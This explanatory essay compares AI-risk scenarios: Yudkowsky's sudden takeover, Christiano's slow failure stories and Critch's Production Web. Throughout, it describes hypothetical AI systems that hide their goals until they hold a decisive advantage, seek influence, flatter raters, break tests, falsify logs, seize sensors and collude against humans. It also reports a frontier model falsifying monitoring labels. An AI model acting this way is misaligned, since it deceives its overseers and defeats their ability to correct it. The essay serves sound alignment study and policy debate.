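# Slow multipolar failure or sudden AI takeover: which story should set alignment priorities

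## Yudkowsky's sudden takeover story and the dispute over speed

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to do what people intend. Researchers who fear that it will fail disagree about what the failure would look like. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects one system, or a few, to outgrow human control quickly and kill everyone. Paul Christiano, who formerly ran alignment research at OpenAI, has described a slower failure, in which people hand the world's business over to many AI systems and gradually lose the ability to understand or steer them.

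The disagreement matters in practice because research time and political effort are scarce. Someone who expects a sudden takeover has reason to put nearly everything into getting one very capable system right, or into stopping anyone from building it. Someone who expects a slow loss of control has more reason to work on regulation and on the oversight of ordinary commercial systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, recommends treating AI forecasts as defence planners treat contingencies, by choosing scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to prepare for, and preparing without waiting for agreement on the odds. But planners still have to decide what to prioritise in their budgets, and for that they need to know what each story assumes.

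### Speed and number are separate questions

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff, or FOOM, lasts days to months, usually because AI is improving AI, and leaves society little time to react. A slow takeoff lasts years, and AI transforms the economy before it far surpasses humans. An outcome is unipolar if one dominant AI system or project shapes it, and multipolar if many do. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to overpower everyone else combined. Even if no one holds such a lead, humans could lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. This is called gradual disempowerment, and it involves no coordinated seizure of power.

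An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what the people it works for want. Outer misalignment occurs when the training objective itself rewards something else, as when a system trained on the approval of human raters learns to exploit their mistakes. Inner misalignment occurs when the system ends up with a goal that differs from its training objective. Either fault can lead to influence-seeking, which is behaviour that gains and keeps power, because power is useful for almost any final goal. A warning shot is a harmful but survivable AI failure that could prompt a stronger response.

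In 2021 Sam Clarke and Samuel Martin sorted seven published takeover stories by three variables: whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and which kind of misalignment causes the takeover. The first two variables give four combinations, and someone had already written a story for each.

| | One system dominates | Many systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | "Brain in a box", the type to which Yudkowsky's story belongs | Andrew Critch's "Flash economy" |
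| **Slow** | Daniel Kokotajlo's story of one system pulling ahead | Christiano's stories; Critch's "Production Web" |

In the "Flash economy", several systems become superintelligent within months, too quickly for regulators but slowly enough for the key breakthrough to spread. They then divide the Earth among themselves. Kokotajlo's story has no sudden jump. AI spreads through the economy until one system invests more than its rivals in hardware and in improving itself, and its lead grows into a decisive strategic advantage.

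The two axes are distinct but related. Clarke and Martin thought a faster takeoff makes a single winner somewhat more likely, because it speeds up AI development more than the spread of new techniques to competitors. A follow-up by Martin, written with Clarke's help, also found a trade-off. Slow stories need strong competitive pressure to explain why people keep deploying dangerous systems for years, while fast stories need little such pressure but must assume an AI that can overpower the world starting from almost nothing.

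### Yudkowsky's argument

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) made the question quantitative by asking how much further improvement each gain produces when an AI system applies its intelligence to improving its own intelligence. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reactor's behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons to which one neutron leads. By analogy, k for an AI is the further improvement that one unit of improvement makes possible. If k stays at a constant value below one, each gain is smaller than the last and the total approaches 1/(1 − k) times the first gain, or ten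 times when k is 0.9. If k stays above one, growth continues until some other resource runs out.

Yudkowsky sketched three cases. In the "fizzle", each gain in performance requires exponentially more computing, and self-improvement gradually stops. In the "combustion", with k just over one, AI raises economic growth gradually, perhaps until world output doubles in somewhere between a month and a year, but no single system pulls ahead of the rest. He attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson. In the "explosion", a system finds large improvements that it can make at once, by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing time on existing computers, without waiting for new chip factories. His evidence for the explosion came largely from evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*,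 so substantial gains in intelligence did not require exponentially more selection. In a footnote he called this argument "incredibly oversimplified", and he presented the size of the returns as an open problem.

Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because a small share of its neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Self-sustaining growth can therefore be slow if each round of reinvestment takes long enough.

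An AI that improves itself is dangerous only if its goals are bad, and the 2013 paper states explicitly that a fast takeoff could turn out well. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that the goals will be bad, in a long list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with at least the breadth of human ability, will kill everyone. One reason is that training selects for behaviour, which doesn't determine the goal a system ends up with. Natural selection, for example, selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans invented contraception. Another is that the training criterion itself can be unsafe, since a system can earn approval from human operators by deceiving or replacing them. Yudkowsky also argues that abilities should carry over to new situations better than alignment does, because training corrects wrong beliefs about the world when they lead to failed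 predictions, but doesn't correct a wrong goal that happens to produce good behaviour in training.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, restated part of this argument more compactly in Shah and Yudkowsky, a discussion from late 2021. Developers select for systems that can carry out ambitious plans, but this doesn't determine what goals the plans serve, and survival and power are useful for most goals. Yudkowsky accepted much of the wording but objected to calling it his "main argument". Shah was more hopeful. He thought there was a real chance that AI would end up with good enough goals without much effort, and that partial safeguards would work until AI was capable enough to help make the world safe.

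In the next step of the story, the AI conceals its goals. An AI that understands its situation and wants something its makers would object to does best by behaving well until nobody can stop it, so its good behaviour in tests is poor evidence about its goals. When it does act, it has a decisive strategic advantage. *AGI Ruin* gives the example of an AI that emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories and persuades or pays an unsuspecting person to mix the resulting proteins, producing molecular machinery that can build weapons. Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound on what a superior intelligence could do, so showing that this method would fail would not refute his argument.

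Finally, there is no second attempt, because the first serious failure kills the engineers who would normally learn from it. However much they experiment on weaker systems, they must still get the "first critical try" right. Those experiments won't reveal every problem, because only an AI that can really defeat its makers faces the choice of whether to do so.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, turned the argument into fiction in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A company called Galvanic runs its new model, Sable, for sixteen hours overnight. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a companion to a video retelling, Sable works on a large set of mathematics problems and reasons in numerical vectors that humans cannot read as they would read English, and the story later includes a global pandemic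 in several waves. An unsigned review, Prometheus Root's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that a new "parallel scaling technique" supplies the sudden jump the plot needs, and that a gradual handover of economic control is at least as plausible. This is a fair complaint about the plot, but how much it weakens the argument depends on how much the argument needs the jump.

Rather little of Yudkowsky's story depends on speed. Only the claim about self-improvement concerns it directly. The mismatch of goals would arise at any pace. Concealment and decisive advantage require the AI to be far more capable than whoever is checking or opposing it, but that gap can open over ten years as well as over a weekend. Speed does add surprise. *AGI Ruin* argues that a sharp gain in ability would break many safeguards at once, whereas a slower gain might break them one by one.

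In her review of the book, the critic Clara Collier called the intelligence explosion "a key plank of the MIRI story" and argued that continuous progress, even if fairly fast, would leave "more than one shot at the goal". *Contra Collier on IABIED* disputes both points. Collier is right that gradual progress gives engineers many tries on systems just below the dangerous level, but it gives them no second try above that level, which was Yudkowsky's claim. The main issue is how closely the last safe system resembles the first dangerous one. If the two are months apart and much alike, most lessons should carry over, and the case for near-certain doom looks weak, though the case for serious danger remains.

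### Many AIs, and what to do

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that competing AIs would not hold each other in check, because twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. Suppose people use one AI to inspect another's designs. If each can read the other's code well enough to verify its commitments, the designer can promise the inspector half of everything in return for approval, and the inspector can check that the promise is binding. Humans cannot make or verify such commitments, so they would be excluded from these deals, and for them a multipolar world would behave like a unipolar one.

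Yudkowsky says that this kind of bargain is beyond AIs of human-level intelligence, so the reply does not show that present-day systems, or slightly better ones, would collude against their overseers. The reply also assumes that none of the bargaining AIs has goals that give weight to humans. One well-aligned superintelligence among the twenty could bargain on humanity's behalf, though its share would depend on its strength.

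The story leads to demanding recommendations. *AGI Ruin* argues that making a weak AI safe achieves little, because somebody else will build a strong one within months or a few years. The first developers must therefore align a system powerful enough for a "pivotal act", an action that stops everyone else from building a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's usual example is destroying every graphics processor, the type of chip on which most AI runs. He does not advocate this, but uses it to indicate how much power a pivotal act requires. Even interpretability research, which tries to read a model's reasoning from its internal workings, has limited value on this view, because knowing that a medium-strength AI is planning to kill people does not tell anyone how to build a stronger one that is not.

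Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to meet this standard. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that on 1 April 2022, in what was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He was also pessimistic about political action, having argued in an earlier discussion that even a handful of major governments could not prevent somebody else from building AGI within months or a couple of years, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

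MIRI now focuses on that political problem. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's central claim is that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, and it calls for an international halt. MIRI researchers have since drafted an agreement that would outlaw research leading towards superintelligence and verify compliance in several ways. They think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they warn that advances in AI could weaken it and acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. This is less of a reversal than it appears, because *AGI Ruin* had already allowed that stopping hardware and software progress everywhere would lift the time limit, while restraint by the leading developers alone would only postpone it.

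Someone could coherently support a halt without being confident of doom. A commenter under *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, apparently the philosopher William MacAskill, grants that a person could put the chance of ruin at 10 per cent and still consider a global moratorium the only workable way to reduce it, but knows of nobody who holds that view. On that view, the case for a moratorium would not depend on the hardest parts of Yudkowsky's argument.

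### Christiano's objection and Yudkowsky's answer

Christiano's essay "Takeoff Speeds" (2018) disputed the first step of the argument. He expected a "slow" takeoff, which he defined as one where world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, against roughly 3 per cent in ordinary times, so even a slow takeoff would bring faster world growth than any on record. Christiano expected lesser AI to have transformed the world before the most powerful AI arrived.

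His reason was that worse versions of a technology are easier to build and usually come first. If a slightly worse AI would be nearly as useful, somebody will have built it, sold it and given it to an army before the better one exists. Anyone able to raise the money to train a world-conquering system could have raised half as much six months earlier to train a weaker one that would still transform the world. Likewise, AIs that are mediocre at improving themselves should come before AIs that are great at it.

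Human evolution is the obvious counterexample to smooth progress, since chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but none of its achievements. Christiano answered that evolution was never selecting for the ability to build things or do science, so that ability could jump as a side effect. AI developers constantly select for usefulness, he argued, so it should rise more smoothly.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky conceded that precursors always exist but denied that their effects must be proportionate. For example, no earlier cryptocurrency had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Small differences in design can have huge effects near a threshold. A nuclear chain reaction dies down at a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 but not at 1.001. He applied the same reasoning to concealment. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of its activity would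 do nothing, to avoid discovery, while one certain of hiding everything would strike. The two may differ only slightly in ability, and the weaker one would give no warning.

He also rejected the economic test. He argued that most of the economy is limited more by the need for permission than by a lack of cleverness. Designing a vaccine, for example, takes a day, but getting it approved takes far longer. He therefore thought growth might stay near 5 per cent a year until everyone dies. Even if Christiano were right about the four-year doubling, Yudkowsky did not see how that would make anyone safer.

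Christiano pressed Yudkowsky for predictions, and one disagreement became fairly concrete. Christiano expected AI to take over AI research by degrees, with the pace of progress doubling after perhaps a year, then six months, then three. He argued that if a system could go from modest to overwhelming ability in a day, an earlier system could have done so in a month and would have taken off first. Yudkowsky said that AI doing all of AI research sounded like something that would happen only after the end of the world. Measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research therefore bear directly on the dispute. Christiano also said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if people refused to use AI for AI research and then suddenly changed their minds, or if total investment leapt from $100 billion to $1 trillion within a year.

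Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about Christiano's economic test. Doubling world output requires both capable AI and quick adoption, and the test can't show which one is missing. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues, without appealing to regulators, that if AI is a small but rapidly growing part of the economy, steady technical progress barely shows in total output until AI is close to dominating it. Failing the test would therefore not show that AI's abilities had jumped suddenly.

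Continuity is also less reassuring than it sounds, because even a gradual takeoff could take only a few years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the researcher Tom Davidson's model of a gradual takeoff has AI going from 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. That is slow by the definition above, but shorter than the terms of many legislatures. Christiano's argument about precursors remains strong, though. Yudkowsky's examples show that a jump without a useful precursor is possible, but not that it is likely for a technology on which many well-funded competitors are working.

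### Can slow experiments block the story?

A more recent paper raises a different difficulty. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, breaks fast catastrophe into six conditions, where "fast" means minutes to a couple of weeks:

1. A superintelligent agent exists.
2. It either has all the knowledge it needs at the start or lacks some of it.
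3. If it lacks some, it acquires the rest quickly.
4. It quickly turns knowledge into control over something that matters, such as critical infrastructure.
5. That knowledge and control together are enough for a catastrophe.
6. It misuses them, and does so quickly.

The third condition is unnecessary if the agent already knows enough. Luuk mainly targets the case in which it doesn't and must invent something physical. Intelligence can suggest better hypotheses, but testing them takes as long as the physical experiments require. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, and experimenters detected it in 2012.

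Luuk supports this with a simulated agent that searches for improvements by testing one hypothesis after another. The agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis; otherwise it picks at random. If r is the share of hypotheses that would help, the chance of a useful pick is β + (1 − β)r. When useful hypotheses are rare, the advantage of one agent over another approaches the ratio of their β values, so an agent at 0.9 is at most nine times as fast as an agent at 0.1. Greater intelligence doesn't shorten the tests themselves. Even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time in the physical setting, where each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 in the digital setting, where each test took one.

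The ninefold limit follows from the values chosen for β and is not a discovery about superintelligence. A weaker baseline gives a thousandfold limit. A more serious problem is that intelligence in the model affects only the choice of the next test. A real system might design experiments that settle many questions at once, run them in parallel, or replace some of them with computation. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, replaced some experiments with computation on a problem that critics had once cited against Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone, the reuse of earlier results and races between competitors.

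Physical experiments still set a minimum time for any step that depends on them. If a test takes a month, no amount of intelligence can reduce it to a minute. Waiting for results can slow self-sustaining growth, as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor. This counts against the version of Yudkowsky's story in which an AI invents nanotechnology within days of becoming active. As Luuk says, a sudden takeover is still possible if the necessary knowledge already exists, or if the decisive actions are purely digital, so that trial and error runs at the speed of computers.

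A delay is also no defence if nobody notices what is going on. An AI that can hide its aims can wait for laboratory results, as human conspirators do. If experiments are slow, the story therefore depends less on speed and more on concealment. The AI must stay undetected for months or years while it orders materials, uses laboratories and deals with people, and each of these contacts is a chance to catch it.

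Luuk therefore recommends restricting what AI systems can know and do, through narrow permissions, independent approval of sensitive actions and physical keys for critical systems. In the simulated digital setting, adding compulsory authorisation steps cut the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. He grants that this strategy is futile if every complex system contains a flaw that leads to critical authority and a superintelligence is sure to find it. Only alignment would then be left. Yudkowsky's confidence depends on something close to that premise. Luuk replies that the AI must find the flaw, get the access to exploit it and act before the defenders respond, and that each step is harder or easier depending on how people built the system.

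## Christiano's two stories of slow failure

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes what could happen if nobody solves intent alignment. In both of its stories, people hand over most of the power themselves by giving AI systems the work of companies, police forces and armies, whereas Yudkowsky's story requires an AI that can hide its aims and then overpower its makers. In Part I, "going out with a whimper", AI systems pursue measurable targets so effectively that human judgement gradually stops mattering. In Part II, "going out with a bang", some systems seek influence and stop cooperating once society could no longer recover from their failure.

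### Part I: pursuing what people can measure

Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can test many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Machine learning largely works by trying many things and keeping what scores well, so Christiano expects it to improve persuasion faster than advice.

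In one of Christiano's examples, a city wants less crime but can only count reported crime. At first the count is a useful proxy, since a patrol that prevents a burglary also prevents a report of one. But the count falls just as much when a victim gives up on reporting. A system that searches widely enough for ways to lower the count will also find ways to reduce reports without reducing crime. Christiano imagines law enforcement that ends up hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens into feeling safe.

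People would notice some of this and respond with better measures and bans on particular abuses. Christiano expects that to work for a while, but eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to correct by thinking about it, so they have AI correct it and judge the result by another measurable target. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really do get richer for a time and the loss of control resembles ordinary corporate lobbying. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

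In the essay's comments, Tobias Baumann asked why AI should make this worse, given that human organisations already chase whatever is easy to measure. Christiano replied that current machine learning is especially good at easily measured goals, though he agreed that advanced AI needn't be. Rohin Shah thought people might solve Part I by default, by using AI to improve their own reasoning. That depends on whether they can tell good help from help that merely sounds good, which is the original difficulty. Carl Shulman doubted that the half-controlled world of Part I could last. He argued that if AI is fairly well aligned, people will use it to undo the manipulation, and if they have lost the power to do that, they will lose nearly everything else too.

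### Part II: influence-seeking and the shock

Training searches through a huge number of policies, or ways of choosing actions, and keeps those that score well. Once the search reaches policies that understand the world, some of them may seek influence. Training wouldn't remove these policies, because scoring well helps them gain influence. For example, a system that wants to control a company would write as excellent a quarterly report as one that wants to help it.

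Christiano says he doesn't know how often this would happen. Influence is useful for many goals, and the intended goal is a narrow target among them, so influence-seekers could be common. But training changes successful policies gradually, so a system might learn roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He finds this only partly reassuring, because if the system still understands the goal imperfectly at that point, a little more influence-seeking could raise its score as much as a little more understanding would. He considers it "very plausible" that influence-seeking appears by default, and possible, though less likely, that it appears almost every time even when developers try hard to prevent it.

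Testing for good behaviour may not help. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem straightforward, then seeming straightforward becomes the best strategy for a system that seeks influence. Testers must be able to detect this pretence, and once AI outthinks people, the testers must also be AI systems, produced by the same kind of training.

For a long time the influence-seekers are useful, earning money for their owners and giving sensible policy advice. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company runs off with the money. The danger comes when society depends on AI too heavily to recover if many systems fail together. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack then sets off a cascade. A few systems misbehave, and the disruption pushes others into conditions unlike their training, so they fail too. Frightened people make matters worse. Christiano also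 describes a version without visible destruction, in which military leaders give an order, nothing happens, and their attempt to respond fails in the same way.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another. He pointed out that every world leader could launch a coup on the same day, but that doesn't make it likely. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) in effect answers this objection by comparing the situation to a revolt. An AI has reason to rebel if it expects the others to join in, but not if it expects them to stay loyal and crush it. A shock that weakens human control can change those expectations, and each defection then makes the next more attractive.

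This explains how many systems could turn against humans at once without any prior agreement, but it doesn't show how close society would be to such a tipping point. Ngo later reread the essay and became less confident in the scenario, because it doesn't specify whether AI would need to control armies or basic infrastructure for a failure to be irrecoverable. His complaint is fair, and it matters for policy because a government that wanted to remain able to recover would need to know which functions not to automate.

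### How fixing small failures could remove the warnings

The 2019 essay adds that if people are good at stopping small failures early, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all". The 2023 talk explains why. Christiano describes a range of ways in which an AI could corrupt the measurements that determine its reward:

- flattering the person who rates it
- writing code that breaks the tests meant to check it
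- falsifying logs to hide errors
- taking over a server so that investigators see nothing wrong
- joining other AIs in disempowering humanity, so that nobody can ever correct the score.

Suppose an AI disables a server, and its developers catch it and give the episode a low reward. Training could teach the AI not to misbehave, or it could equally teach it to misbehave only when no human will ever be able to assign the low reward. Both policies avoid the low reward, and Christiano says it is unclear which one training would produce. For an AI that learned the second policy, any half-measure would be a mistake, because people would discover and correct it. He therefore doesn't expect failures to grow steadily from small to large. An AI might make a few small attempts, learn that they fail, and then behave well until it could succeed completely.

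This doesn't mean developers should leave small failures alone. But a fall in observed misbehaviour has two possible explanations, and developers can't tell them apart from behaviour in ordinary tests. Christiano's talk suggests one precaution, which is not to use every serious incident as a training example of what not to do. Incidents kept out of training remain useful as evidence.

In 2023 he put the chance of such outcomes at "tens of percent" and thought laboratories would probably be able to demonstrate the problem clearly in advance if it was real. In *Returning to ARC* (2026) he writes that evidence from the last few years has only made it look more likely that models would keep seeking reward while trying harder to avoid penalties.

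### Misreadings of the 2019 essay

Because the essay rejects the picture of a sudden, malicious takeover, some readers concluded that nobody dies in it. The journalist Dylan Matthews, writing in Vox, read Part I as ending in human irrelevance and "influence" as influence over people's opinions. Shulman complained that the essay's wording invited this reading. Christiano agreed that he had miscommunicated the end state. By influence he also meant control of the military, and he expected a robot takeover perhaps a year or so after things went badly wrong. He had focused on the earlier period because it was the last time people could have done something.

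*The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow"* points out that the systems in both parts are equally capable agents. It corrects another misreading, which its writer had shared, that Part I concerns narrow tools with no goals of their own. The systems differ in the objective they learn. In Part I they learn to produce high scores instead of what people want, and in Part II they learn to seek influence and to cooperate only while that helps them gain it.

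The essay also doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's kind of story. Christiano writes that with a fast enough takeoff his expectations "start to look more like the caricature", with the same basic problems occurring inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world. His idea of a slow takeoff is also fairly quick. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, he guessed that AI would go from doubling human productivity to making human labour obsolete in one to five years.

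### The 2021 story: better sensors, same goal

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) gives much more detail than the essay. It describes outer misalignment and begins with an economic boom. AI runs factories, warehouses and construction sites, designs the robots that work in them, and decides where to invest. Automated systems finance new computing centres and robots build them. At this stage people still understand what is happening, and many are making a lot of money. The US defence establishment no longer knows what a war would look like, but it mainly wants the boom to go as fast in America as in China, because falling a few years behind could make the country irrelevant.

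Then the work becomes too complicated to inspect. Engineers can't say why one factory design is better than another, so they can no longer train an AI to produce designs that look good to them. People judge the AI's work by its results instead, and see that the products sell, the investment accounts grow and the cities survive in war games.

Judging by results soon goes wrong because bad results can be made to look good. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, where the balance rises until the client tries to withdraw it. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones that have let the enemy take a city corrupt its communications so that everything appears fine.

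People fix each of these problems. The adviser's training now includes a large penalty for any fraud a client eventually discovers. If someone later corrects an audit, the corrected figure counts. Satellites check what the city's own communications report. The fixes work because the AI can predict that its deception would eventually come to light. An adviser that expects a penalty next year has a reason not to run a Ponzi scheme today. People then add more layers, with auditors for the auditors, cameras in the auditors' offices and a hundred other cameras in case someone tampers with one.

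Meanwhile the automated economy keeps growing. Factories mostly make parts for other factories, and chief executives get their talking points from AI assistants. People could still shut everything down while experts work out what is happening, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its AI systems can produce good forecasts of that outcome. When criminals start using drones that nobody can trace, new regulations and surveillance make the attacks traceable again. People can see that they are safe, though few understand how the regulations work.

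Warnings also gradually lose their value. Some AI watchdogs can always describe a frightening possibility, so people stop listening. Auditors trained to be sceptical always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in terms a human would follow. An inspector who takes a factory apart can't tell what the machinery is for.

In the end the systems seize the sensors. They insert security flaws into some and destroy others, take over data centres, and replace the training data with data that always shows good results. They stop or kill anyone who would intervene. In reply to a reader, Christiano said that humans would most likely either die incidentally during the takeover or survive, powerless, on a negligible share of the world's resources.

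The series of fixes fails because none of them changes what the systems are trying to do. Each penalises deception that people eventually discover, so the systems aim for a world in which people never discover anything wrong. Honest work achieves this as long as people can check independently, but permanent control of every sensor achieves it more reliably. Once the systems have seized that control, people can no longer penalise them for it. Keeping the measurements ahead would have required people to come up with new things to check, but people think far more slowly than the automated economy changes.

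### How likely is it, and why does nobody raise the alarm?

The story differs from what Christiano expects in three ways: alignment is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He places it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations on each. It also assumes that inner misalignment is a surprisingly small problem. He thinks failure would usually come earlier if systems had hidden goals of their own. In the story, the world goes from "kind-of-weird" to runaway change in about three years, which he finds a bit fast. His own guess is three to thirty years, and he thinks a slower takeoff would be significantly less frightening because people would have time to solve the problem.

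Readers asked why no inspector AI earns a reward by exposing the plot. Christiano answered that if an AI could explain the danger in terms people understood, people would train it to do so. His story therefore needs a plan that doesn't look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every problem with it, perhaps because it depends on tiny machines or interacting software that no human can follow. He conceded that this is one of the main ways the story is more pessimistic than his default view. The AIs also needn't be on the same side. They compete all the time, including for customers, but many would do well in a world where humans are deluded.

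One reader found society's competence the least plausible part. Christiano also doubts it, and mentions a likely family of stories in which AI commits fraud everywhere and the systems for correcting it collapse much earlier. Assuming competence still helps the argument, because if even a society that fixes every fraud it finds can lose control, then diligence alone isn't enough. A less competent society would fail sooner, though its failures would also be easier to see.

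Another reader suggested using AI negotiators to arrange an international halt while people are frightened but still able to stop. Christiano didn't think this was infeasible, and said it might be the easiest way to avoid the failure. His story therefore supports diplomacy as well as technical research.

### The research that follows from the stories

Christiano concludes that intent alignment should be the priority. He considers every machine in the 2021 story misaligned, because each looks for plans that people will approve of in hindsight, whether or not those plans give people what they want. He told Filan that one misaligned AI would be like a bad employee, but that in a world with ten such employees for every human, the employees would probably determine what happens.

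People also need a way to judge work that they can't evaluate unaided, which researchers call scalable oversight. In one approach, debate, AI systems argue so that a less capable judge can decide between them. In June 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published work on a form of debate meant to prevent obfuscation, in which a debater hides a flaw in an argument too complicated to check. The field remains immature. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols*, a paper listed by the research training programme MATS, notes that researchers had proposed many methods but had no systematic way to compare them. Using AI to monitor AI also carries the risk that Part II describes. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported that a frontier model had falsified AI-monitoring labels.

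The seizure of the sensors leads to a more specific research problem, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) took up in *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit that Christiano founded. They imagine an AI that predicts what cameras will show, and a planner that picks the actions whose predicted footage looks best. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The predictor has to account for the tampering to predict the footage, so it contains information that the footage doesn't show. The problem is to train a "reporter" that answers questions using the information inside the predictor.

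The obvious method is to train the reporter on questions whose answers people already know, but the reporter might then learn to give the answers that a human watching the footage would believe. These match the honest answers on every question people can check, but differ when the cameras are wrong, which is when people need the reporter. *Two challenges for ELK* (eliciting latent knowledge) describes this failure to report the AI's own beliefs as the central challenge that ARC identified. In an early round of a 2022 prize competition, ARC awarded $70,000 for proposals from eight people, but the problem remained open.

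ARC has since moved away from the approaches in that report, according to a summary of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, though it still pursues the same broader goal. It now looks for mechanistic explanations of neural networks. These should let researchers estimate how often a network will do something by analysing its workings, more efficiently than by running it many times and counting. ARC has developed such estimates for some mathematical problems and launched a public contest to improve its estimates for a simple type of random network. Christiano, who returned as executive director in 2026, says ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks.

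In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives the programme roughly a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He estimates that ARC's work could reduce the risk of takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. Even success might leave part of the tampering problem unsolved. With a good explanation, people could estimate how likely an investigation would be to find something horribly wrong, and that estimate should jump when an AI begins a takeover. But it might not jump if the AI could take over so thoroughly that an investigation would find nothing. Christiano says closing this gap would require a way to ask about the causes of what people observe, not just the observations.

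Other researchers try to extract hidden knowledge from existing language models. A summary of *MechELK* (2026) reports that its method recovered 78.3 per cent of the correct answers that models held internally when their output was wrong. The method's main test, TruthfulQA, consists of questions whose answers people already know, so the result is little evidence of how well the method works when nobody can check the answers.

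In 2021 Christiano was lukewarm about the urgency of doing alignment research before the crisis arrives. He expected enormous effort on alignment during the boom, much of it by AI assistants, and wrote that advance work might be especially valuable only if takeoff were much faster or society's response much worse. On that view, the slow story gives less reason than Yudkowsky's to work on alignment early.

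By 2026 Christiano puts more weight on preparation. He gives a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods for alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. If they do, he expects delay to buy months or years, not decades, and immediate threats to take up much of people's attention. AI systems may speed up many things while still producing conceptual research that is "slop", optimised to look good in the short term. This would be the failure described in Part I, occurring in the research meant to fix it, and it makes a slow takeoff a weaker reason to wait.

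## Critch's Production Web and gradual disempowerment: is the problem alignment or coordination?

Christiano's main remedy for the failures in his stories is to build AI systems that try to do what people want. Andrew Critch, then an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that this would be enough. His 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes ways humanity could die out without any one person, company or AI system causing it.

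### The Production Web

The main story begins with software that helps managers. It analyzes a company's cash flow and communications, recommends decisions and eventually directs the staff itself. Companies that are slow to adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies make deals faster, so they increasingly trade with one another. Together with robotic factories, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years most of their human workers have left, with generous retirement packages.

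For a time people do very well, because the companies sell them many goods at low prices. The low prices also make the companies hard to challenge in court, since antitrust law mainly targets harm to consumers. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people are sure that the companies aren't serving humanity, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

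Critch retells the story with different details, but the ending is always the same. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose significance. Critch calls this pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that the outcome persists whichever actor carries out each step.

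Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one member to stay away. In the Production Web, competition keeps the companies on course, because a company that keeps its slower human managers loses business to one that doesn't. Aligning or shutting down one company's AI would not remove that pressure.

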